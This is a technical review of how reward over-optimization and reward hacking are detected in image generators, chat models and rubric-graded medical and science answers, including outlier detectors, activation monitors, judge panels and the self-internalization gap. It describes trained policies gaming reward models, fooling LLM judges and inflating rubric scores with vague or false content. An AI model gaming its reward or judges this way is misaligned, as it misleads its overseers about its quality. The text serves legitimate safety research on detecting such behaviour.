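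Suppose an image I consists of D numbers and the encoder f turns it into d numbers, where d is smaller than D. For a small change of size ε in direction v,

f(I + εv) ≈ f(I) + ε × Df(I)v

where Df(I) is the matrix of the encoder's slopes at that image. If Df(I)v is zero, the encoder's output doesn't change to first order, and neither does the reward R:

R(I + εv) = R(I) + o(ε)

The last term is a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. There are at least D − d independent directions of this kind. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 786,432 numbers, so an encoder with 768 outputs leaves at least 785,664 such directions, or 99.9% of the total.

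For example, if an image has two pixels and the encoder records only their total brightness, two grey pixels with values of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same code as a white pixel and a black pixel with values of 1 and 0. Training could replace one image with the other without affecting the reward.

Any smooth score has such directions, because its gradient is a single direction and its slope is zero in all the other dimensions. But scores computed from the same encoder also miss the same changes. If CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor use the same version of CLIP, for example, a change that doesn't alter CLIP's image embedding will affect neither score.

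The proposition explains why the reward may not fall, but not why training would make the images worse. A step purely in these directions can't raise the reward to first order, but a step can combine a small change that raises the reward with a harmful change that the encoder does not register. The reward then provides no signal to undo the harm.

Combining several encoders should help, because a change would then have to go undetected by all of them, but the evidence is mixed. Tighkhorshid and colleagues got their best results with four encoders. On small images, however, the four-encoder reward gave an error of 18.60, compared with 18.84 for CLIP alone, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adding only LPIPS to CLIP raised the error to 23.21.

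### Choosing the training length with a held-out measure

That error is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the features of a set of generated images with those of a reference set. With a single feature, it would be

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the feature in each set. If both sets have the same mean, but the standard deviation is 1 for real images and 0.4 for generated ones, the FID is 0.36. FID can therefore reveal both a shift in the images and a loss of variety.

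Tighkhorshid and colleagues did runs of 20 epochs, or rounds of training, on 512-by-512 images. All the encoder-based rewards they plotted peaked between epochs 12 and 17. When they continued one run to 50 epochs, the images stayed stable for a few epochs past the 20th and then got worse. By epoch 35, the images contained structured artifacts that the reward did not penalize.

The researchers therefore used FID to decide how long to train. They generated a small set of images from prompts or object classes that they kept out of both training and the final evaluation, and chose 20 epochs for the large images and 100 for images of 64 by 64 pixels. They then used the last checkpoint of every run.

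This approach uses few resources, but it doesn't monitor each run, so a run that goes wrong early continues to the planned end. The training length also has to be set separately for each kind of image, since over-optimization began later on the small images, where doubling the training length changed FID by less than 1.5. The researchers did not measure FID over longer training on the large images, so the evidence of later damage comes from looking at the images.

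FID values also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. The teacher for the small images had an FID of 13.74 in this study, but 1.36 in its original publication. A developer can compare checkpoints whose FIDs were calculated under one protocol, but can't reuse an alarm threshold from another paper.

### When the measures mislead

A user may want less diversity, as when a shop wants all its product photos to have the same lighting and background. Removing bad images can also reduce diversity. Suppose 30% of a model's images are botched, and each is at a distance of 0.8 from every other image, while good images are 0.6 apart. The average distance between images is about 0.70. If training eliminates the botched images, the average drops to 0.60, which could set off a diversity alarm even though the images have improved.

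A version of DAV with a KL penalty may be an example of a harmless loss of diversity. Lee and colleagues report that LPIPS, used here to measure diversity, fell from 0.65 to 0.58, while ImageReward rose from 0.90 to 1.13. When only diversity falls, developers should look at the images before stopping the run.

High diversity doesn't rule out over-optimization either. The method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* improved reward and diversity on average. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, however, the FID between its images and the starting model's was 2–4% higher than for competing fine-tuning methods.

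A steady preference score can also mislead, because it may share errors with the beauty score, as reward models in an ensemble do. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined widely used rewards for beauty, human preference and prompt alignment. Each introduced its own biases, but all failed to penalize structural artifacts. If a developer trained a generator on a beauty score and used a preference score as a check, both scores could stay high as malformed images became more common. The researchers trained a separate reward to detect artifacts, using a limited number of labelled examples.

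An independent check is easier to build when a property other than the rewarded one can be measured. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model to design DNA sequences that strongly activate genes. They trained two predictors of this activity on separate data, using one as the reward and the other for evaluation. As a further check, they used a classifier for a different property, how accessible the DNA is inside the cell. For images, the closest equivalent to this classifier is an artifact detector.

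### Raising the score without collapse

In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) raised the aesthetic score with almost no loss of diversity. They left the image generator, SDXL-Turbo, unchanged and trained a second network to adjust its starting noise. This network changes the direction of the noise but keeps its overall size, and a KL penalty discourages large changes.

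The evaluation used 100 held-out prompts, with eight images per prompt. The model trained on the aesthetic score kept 99.2% of the original LPIPS diversity and 99.7% of the diversity measured with DINOv2, another image encoder. PickScore and ImageReward, which were not part of the reward, also rose, as did two measures of image quality that don't use the prompt.

The aesthetic score rose by only 0.06, from 6.12 to 6.18. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, DRaFT raised the score about thirty times as much, though with a different generator and different prompts. Kim and colleagues may not have pushed the score far enough to cause collapse. They also measured diversity only among images for the same prompt, so they could have missed a background or style that recurred across prompts.

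DAS is stronger evidence that collapse can be avoided, because it raised the aesthetic score by 1.82 points with no measured loss of diversity. However, it has to repeat its search for every new image. Among the fine-tuned models in that comparison, DAV had the highest score and kept its prompt alignment, but its LPIPS diversity fell by 18%.

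## Chat models: abnormal activity inside the network

The measures for image generators start from finished images, but with a chat model, developers can also examine the numbers the network computes while it reads or writes an answer. At each token, every layer receives a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, and passes on a revised version. If over-optimized answers produce unusual hidden states, a detector might flag those answers without a description of a bad answer. Researchers have looked for such signals in the reward model as it scores an answer and in the policy as it writes one.

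### Compressing what the reward model keeps

An ordinary reward model computes its score from a hidden state that holds a great deal of information about the answer. Some of it has nothing to do with quality and merely happened to accompany the preferred answers in the training data. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added an information bottleneck to remove it. An encoder turns each answer into a much shorter list of numbers, and a small second network computes the reward from that list alone. Training maximizes

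I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where X is a pair of answers, Y is the human choice between them and S is the compressed version. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards information that predicts the choice. The second penalizes any other information about the answers, and β sets the size of the penalty.

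Neither term is easy to compute, so the researchers optimize an approximation. The encoder gives each number in the list a mean m and a standard deviation s, and training penalizes its KL divergence from a standard normal distribution:

KL = (m² + s² − 1)/2 − ln s

A number that always has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 carries no information about the answer and incurs no penalty. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 incur a penalty of about 2.3 nats. If β is 0.1, this lowers the training objective by 0.23, so using the number helps only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

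The bottleneck can't remove a bias in the labels. If people tended to choose flattering answers, flattery would help predict their choices, so training would tend to preserve it in the encoder's output.

In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold reward fell late in training when the policy learned from an ordinary reward model. The gold reward kept rising with InfoRM, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

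### Outliers in the compressed space

The same compression let the researchers detect over-optimization. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model, collected its answers before and after reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 mark the over-optimized ones. They plotted the compressed answers with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map. Most of the marked answers lay far from the starting model's answers. In reward models without a bottleneck, outliers corresponded only weakly to over-optimized answers.

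Miao and colleagues turned this observation into a number, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI):

1. Group the trained policy's compressed answers into clusters. The researchers used DBSCAN, an algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
2. Find the centre of each cluster and measure its distance d to the nearest answer from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

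Suppose 100 answers form a single cluster at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest starting answer, so the CSI is 100 × 0.1 = 10. If 10 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, the CSI rises to 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 5 = 59. Because the index is a sum, it grows with the number of answers, so a developer has to use the same number at every checkpoint.

In a run with an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The jump coincided with the appearance of outliers, which the index measures, but this doesn't show how many steps passed between the first loss of quality and the alarm. The researchers acknowledge that their method has some latency. It also requires running the model on a set of test prompts.

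The second step also has a weakness. If the starting model refused even one harmless question, a large cluster of similar refusals after training could lie right next to that refusal. The cluster's distance would be close to zero, and the CSI would hardly change even though a rare fault had become common.

### Mahalanobis distance

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the CSI with a measure that compares each answer with the whole distribution of starting answers. The Mahalanobis distance of a compressed answer s is

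D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where μ is the mean of the starting model's compressed answers and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions are correlated. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the starting answers vary little.

If the starting answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. This gives each new answer a p-value, the chance that a starting answer would lie at least as far out. With two dimensions, the p-value is e^(−D²/2).

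If the starting answers are centred on (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically and no correlation, then D² = (x/2)² + (y/0.5)².

| Answer | Position | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | p-value | Outlier at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.32 | No |
| B | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| C | (4, 1) | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.018 | No |

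B is the closest to the centre by ordinary distance, but it is the only outlier because starting answers almost never vary that much vertically. In the researchers' own data, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily by ordinary distance, while Mahalanobis distance separated them clearly.

The alarm signal is the share of answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, which the paper calls the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). At a threshold of 0.01, 1% of the starting model's answers would in theory count as outliers. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers discarded extreme starting answers to make the reference data look more normal. In two dimensions, discarding the most extreme 5% would shrink the estimated spread enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 2%. A developer could avoid this by holding back some starting answers and setting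 the threshold so that only 1% of them count as outliers.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and prompts from 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 marked as hacked consistently had larger distances than normal ones. During training with an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The detector can therefore monitor a policy trained on a different reward model, using InfoRM only for measurement.

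The researchers also used the MOP to decide when to stop a run with an ordinary reward model. On both test sets, the resulting policy did better than one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. This is some of the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-4 again evaluated the answers, but this time it judged which ones most people would prefer, without a list of faults to look for.

The MOP also helped to choose training settings. Outliers multiplied late in training only when β was below 0.1, and a comparison of win rates also favoured 0.1. In other runs, the researchers subtracted the distance from the reward. A low MOP is weaker evidence in those runs because training directly pushed it down.

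### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

InfoRM requires developers to train a special reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for a signal in the policy itself. They define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output:

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

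If the input is (3, −1, 2) and the output is (1, −2, 0.5), the energies are 6 and 3.5, so the loss is 2.5. For a whole answer, the researchers average the loss over all tokens. They focus on the final layer, where the pattern was most consistent across models.

In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning, mainly because the final layer's output shrank. It rose more for hacked answers than for normal ones. Some increase is normal, so a developer would need to decide how much is too much for each model.

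The paper offers a theorem to explain why energy loss should accompany hacking. It concerns the mutual information between the prompt X and the answer Y, which is low when the answer hardly depends on the prompt:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + ln √(2πσ²)

Here E is the average over prompts, σ is a positive constant, and α is the average output energy minus the average input energy. The researchers infer that when the energy loss is below −α, increasing it lowers this upper bound, which would tend to make answers less relevant to their prompts.

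The formula doesn't support this conclusion. By definition, −α is the average energy loss, so the first term depends only on how much the loss varies between prompts. For example, if training raises the losses on three prompts from 1, 2 and 3 to 11, 12 and 13, the variance stays at 2/3 and the bound doesn't change. Even if the bound fell, the true value would not have to fall unless the two were close.

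The inequality also can't hold for every positive σ. If all prompts had the same energy loss, choosing σ = 0.1 would give an upper bound of about −1.4 nats on the mutual information, which is never negative. The error is in a step of the proof that is valid only if a probability density cannot exceed 1, although the proof defines that density as an infinitely narrow spike.

The case for energy loss therefore rests on the experiments. One measured relevance directly by comparing how predictable an answer is with and without its prompt. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is fairly predictable even without the question, whereas a specific recipe is much easier to predict given the dish the user asked for. Answers with an excessive rise in energy loss depended less on their prompts in all three models tested.

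In another experiment, Miao and colleagues penalized changes in energy loss from the starting model. With Llama3-8B on a general set of instructions, GPT-4 judged the resulting answers better than those from ordinary training in 68% of comparisons and worse in 12%, with the rest tied. Against training with a KL penalty, the figures were 51% and 20%. This suggests that energy loss is connected to quality, although a measure that works as a penalty may not detect over-optimization accurately.

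The summarization results are weaker evidence. GPT-4 could not reliably identify hacked summaries, so the researchers labeled outliers in InfoRM's compressed space as hacked. The results therefore show that two internal signals agree, but neither signal is based on a judgment of the summaries themselves.

### A reward model that favoured apologies

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this so persistently that training collapsed.

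To see whether hacking was detectable in the policy's hidden states, the researchers hand-sorted answers to 100 test prompts into eight hacked and eight normal ones per prompt. They fed each answer through Llama3-8B, averaged the final hidden states over the answer's tokens and compared the averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.67 between hacked answers, 0.75 between normal answers and 0.45 between a hacked answer and a normal one.

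The two groups clearly differ, but this may be simply because hidden states reflect an answer's wording and meaning. A set of apologies would probably have similar hidden states even if apologizing were the right response. The experiment also began with people identifying the hacked answers, which is the task a detector is supposed to perform.

Huang and colleagues found that the policy's hidden states for the same text changed considerably across training steps 60, 120, 180 and 240. A detector that compares the policy's hidden states with a reference built at one checkpoint may therefore produce false alarms at a later one. InfoRM avoids this problem because its encoder stays fixed, so any movement in the compressed space comes from changes in the answers.

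R2M uses the policy's hidden states to improve the reward model rather than to detect over-optimization. It feeds them into the reward model and retrains a small part of that model at each step. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6% when it received hidden states from Llama3-8B. The trained policy's win rate on a chat benchmark that corrects for length rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. With random noise in place of the hidden states, the win rate was 25.4%, so the hidden states contain useful information about quality.

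However, R2M adds no new external preference labels. It retrains the reward model by treating the highest-scoring answer in each group as the best and the lowest-scoring as the worst. If an apology still gets the highest score, the update could strengthen the error.

### Flagging reward hacking token by token

A detector can also learn from examples of hacking. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B on mixtures of ordinary instructions and reward-hacking examples. Hacking examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of each mixture.

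The monitor reads the activity in the model's last four layers at every token. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. After a step that reduces the number of features, a simple classifier estimates the probability of hacking. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

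The researchers trained the monitor only on the 0% and 100% versions, so the mixtures tested whether it worked on models it had not seen. They compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The table gives the F1 scores for answers written without a separate reasoning stage.

| Share of hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
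| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These high scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were really hacked. If 90% of a model's answers were hacked, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.95. The usual F1 score is undefined when a model has no hacked answers and the monitor raises no alarms, so the perfect scores in the first row must use some other convention.

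The classifier's training labels recorded which version of the model produced the activity, not whether a particular answer hacked the task. The classifier could have learned any difference between models trained on the two datasets, such as their style. The monitor's average probability rose with the share of hacking examples, but a style detector might do the same. The comparison with GPT-4o's judgments makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

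Averaging over tokens can also hide a brief hack, just as averaging the distance from a trusted policy can hide a few days of hacking in the COVID simulation.

Reading the network's activity at each token could allow a warning before the answer is complete, but the hacking signal peaked at different times in different models. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the signal in Llama was strongest early and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. An alarm tuned to the first 64 tokens of Llama's reasoning might therefore miss hacking in Qwen.

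Wilhelm and colleagues note that they used one hacking dataset, a few fairly small models and an AI judge. They also compared separately fine-tuned models instead of checkpoints from a single run in which hacking gradually emerged, so their results don't show how early the monitor would detect hacking during training.

### Hacks that are not on the list

In the InfoRM papers and the chat experiments on energy loss, GPT-4 checked answers for known patterns to decide which were hacked. The prompt in the 2025 InfoRM paper lists severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. An answer that flattered the user or invented a source could pass all three checks and count as normal.

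This can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose 100 answers are hacked in ways on the list and another 100 in a way nobody has thought of. A detector that flags 95 of the first group and 5 of the second appears to catch 95% of hacked answers but catches only 50%. A detector that found the unknown hack would also score worse, because each correct alarm would count as a false one. Miao and colleagues report that people agreed with GPT-4's labels more than 95% of the time, which supports the individual labels but doesn't show that the list is complete.

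In principle, an outlier detector can find hacks that no one has described, which is its main advantage over a classifier trained on examples. But as with the image rewards, it misses changes that its encoder does not register. An invented source, for example, could earn the same reward as a real one without making the answer an outlier. The detector and the reward also often come from the same preference data, so they can share errors, as members of an ensemble do.

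### When an outlier is an improvement

Distance in a compressed space, like distance from a trusted policy, measures how unusual an answer is, not how good it is. For example, if the starting model never checked its arithmetic and training taught it to check, the better answers might well be outliers.

In the InfoRM experiments, normal answers from the trained policies stayed close to those from the starting model, even in runs that clearly improved the policy, so ordinary progress did not set off the alarm. But these runs made fairly small models somewhat more helpful and harmless, and they don't show what would happen if training gave a model a new skill. In the R2M experiments, the better policies had moved further from their starting point by KL divergence than the policies from standard training, so a larger change can accompany a better result.

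When the MOP rises, it therefore makes sense to read the outliers next to the starting model's answers to the same prompts. If 5% of 1,000 answers are outliers, that means 50 comparisons. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the other 950, because the outliers alone can't reveal a hack that the encoder fails to register.

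## Medical and science answers graded by rubric

Many medical and scientific questions have no single correct answer that a program could check, so developers often train models on them using an LLM judge that scores each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. The score can be misleading if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems and proposed a warning signal that doesn't require a judge.

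### From checklist to reward

The reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earns:

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. The policy recommends plenty of fluids and children's fever medicine. It also recommends watching for a stiff neck and seeing a doctor if the fever gets very high.

| Criterion | Weight | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
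|---|---|---|---|
| Names at least two warning signs | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | 3 | Met | Met |
| States that aspirin is unsafe for children | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The lenient judge makes three different mistakes here, and Mahmoud and colleagues found all three kinds in their training runs:

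- **Partial credit for a compound criterion.** The answer names one warning sign, but the criterion requires two.
- **Treating implicit content as explicit.** Recommending a children's medicine may imply that aspirin is unsafe, but the answer never says so.
- **Imprecise matching.** A very high fever and a long-lasting one are both reasons to see a doctor, but they are different reasons.

If the lenient judge supplies the reward, GRPO has no reason to favour an answer that names a second warning sign over this one.

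### Two training judges and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They graded the results with a separate panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

Before training, the researchers compared each candidate judge with the panel's majority verdict on the starting model's answers.

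| Training judge | Field | Agreed with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLM judges favour answers from their own model family even when the rubric is objective, and that a majority vote across judges from five families reduces this bias.

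Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Panel members scored between 79 and 82, and the strong training judge scored about 80. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this test, the panel is clearly better than the weak judge but hardly better than the strong one.

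### The exploitation rate

The exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's apparent progress is false. It takes the criteria that the training judge newly credited over a stretch of training and gives the share that all three panel members reject. The table works through six example criteria.

| Criterion | Training judge, before | Training judge, after | Panel members rejecting it after | Result |
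|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 | Exploited |
| B | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 | Exploited |
| C | Not met | Met | 2 of 3 | New credit, disputed |
| D | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 | New credit, confirmed |
| E | Met | Met | 3 of 3 | Not new, so ignored |
| F | Not met | Not met | 3 of 3 | Not credited, so ignored |

Two of the four newly credited criteria are exploited, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The proxy reward has risen by four criteria, but the panel unanimously confirms only one of them.

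The rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science under the weak judge, but showed no upward trend under the strong judge. The problem persisted in larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rise in the share of a judge's credits that are wrong is better evidence of hacking than the level of that share. Suppose that before training has exploited anything, a judge credits 30 of 100 criteria and 10 of those credits are wrong, which is close to the weak judge's error rate in medicine. A third of its credits are already wrong, so an alarm set at 30% would go off immediately. A sensible threshold therefore has to be relative to the rate early in the run.

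The exploitation rate also doesn't show when to stop. Even at 65%, the other 35% of new credits may include real improvements, and those can outweigh the harm for a while. The rate is more useful for finding criteria the judge misapplies, because developers can read the exploited cases and rewrite the criteria or the judge's instructions.

### When quality peaked

With the weak judge, the policy's reward kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 around step 250 and had fallen to 0.36 by step 450.

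The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the grading.

| Step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-judge policy peaked at step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues write that it then lost 25% of its gain, but their scores show a loss of 0.015 from a gain of 0.078, or about 19%. The strong-judge policy kept 97% of its gain.

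HealthBench is a useful second check because it uses different rubrics and a different judge, but it can share a bias towards long answers. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, corrects for this with

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

where c is 0.0000294 for one version of the benchmark, HealthBench Professional, and 0.0000784 for another, HealthBench Hard. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run, the average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The smaller correction would remove about 0.04 of the gain of roughly 0.10, and the larger one would remove all of it. Neither value of c was meant for the version they used, so this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that length could explain much of the improvement.

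### How many opinions a panel provides

Three judges that make the same mistakes are worth little more than one, as with ensembles of reward models. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among three judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge was right on 91–93% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For example, if two judges each err on 8% of items, they would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if independent, but on about 5% at 7.7 times that rate.

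Adding judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that juries of rubric judges did not reliably beat the best single judge.

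More varied judges can provide more information. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to six frontier judges, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the added judges were less accurate, and the majority vote of all eleven was slightly worse than that of the three frontier models alone. So the best panel for detecting shared errors may differ from the one with the most accurate verdicts.

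These correlations come from other models and tasks, so they can't be applied directly to Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, but they affect how to read its unanimous verdicts. Because all three members must reject a criterion, the exploitation rate is too low when an answer fools one of them, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound. But the rate will be too high if all three are wrongly strict about the same criterion.

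A policy may also learn to fool judges it has never trained against. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes policies trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' outputs also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

### The self-internalization gap

Panels are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. The idea is to compare how the policy answers when it has the rubric with how it answers when it has only the question. If training is working, the policy should come to answer well without the rubric. At each checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

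1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample answers to a set of prompts.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the policy gives these answers with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the log probability that the same policy gives the same answers.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3.

The result is the self-internalization gap. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write such answers unprompted. The average difference is an estimate of a KL divergence:

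gap ≈ −KL(policy with rubric ‖ policy without rubric) per token

This use of KL divergence compares the policy with itself under two sets of instructions, whereas earlier uses compared it with the starting model. A large move away from the starting model therefore doesn't count against the policy.

| Illustrative checkpoint | Log probability with rubric | Log probability without rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
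| Start | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Middle | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Late | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

The gap is closest to zero at the middle checkpoint, so a developer using this signal would keep that one.

In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score across checkpoints was between 0.91 and 0.97. These high correlations are less impressive because both numbers rise for much of a run. In the medical run with the weak judge, even the step number, which contains no information about quality, had a correlation of about 0.77 with the panel's score.

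The timing of the peaks is stronger evidence. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the two smaller policies: step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. With the strong judge, both peaked near the end, so stopping at the gap's peak would not have ended a run early while it was still improving by the panel's measure.

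When the curve is flat, whether the peaks match exactly depends partly on luck. In a separate set of measurements of the smallest policy, the panel's score was 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350. The quality lost by choosing a given checkpoint is a better measure. Choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, while choosing by training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap was clearly the better guide, but both methods lost little in these runs.

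### Why the gap works, and when it should fail

A plausible explanation is that the policy can already write answers that satisfy the rubric, but can't work out which criteria apply without seeing it. When the starting model was shown the rubric, the panel gave it 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. Without the rubric, the policies trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 and 0.36. The answers from step 1 are therefore a much better target than anything the policy writes without the rubric, and the weak judge doesn't help define them. When the policy starts writing more vague passages that only the weak judge credits, it assigns less probability to these better answers, and the gap widens.

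This explanation holds only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. If the policy learned to write the same template with or without the rubric, the two log probabilities would be identical and the gap would be zero. Throughout training, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade the answers from step 1 to check for this. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. A developer would need to repeat this check, so the method still needs an outside judge occasionally.

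The researchers also considered whether the gap closes because answers get longer. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. If length were responsible, the gap should have closed more with the weak judge, but in that run it stopped closing and then widened.

The self-internalization gap should also stop being informative if developers train on it. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. They gave the rubric to a frozen copy of the starting model and trained the policy, which did not see the rubric, to match the copy's token probabilities. This removes the judge from training and directly reduces a quantity similar to the gap.

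An audit of the medical answers found that false claims still became more common. Before training, the model made 15.8 factual claims per answer, of which 30.5% (about 5) were false. After this training, it made 25.8, of which 35.1% (about 9) were false. After training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it made 38.4, of which 45.1% (about 17) were false. A language model did the audit, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, a policy can become more like a model that has the rubric while its answers become less accurate.

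The most basic limitation of the gap is that it depends on the rubric being correct. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives an example in which an automatically generated rubric awarded 64 more points to an answer that claimed false certainty than to an honest one. Mahmoud and colleagues instruct the policy to stay truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood, which may help in such cases but can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

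### When the rubric itself is the problem

To test for such omissions, the researchers had the panel's models compare answers from the starting model and the final policy of the strong-judge medical run. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The same models judged both times, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

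| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The self-internalization gap did not reveal this loss. At the end of this run, both the gap and the panel's rubric-based score were still near their best values. A stronger training judge reduced the loss but did not prevent it. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points during training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one.

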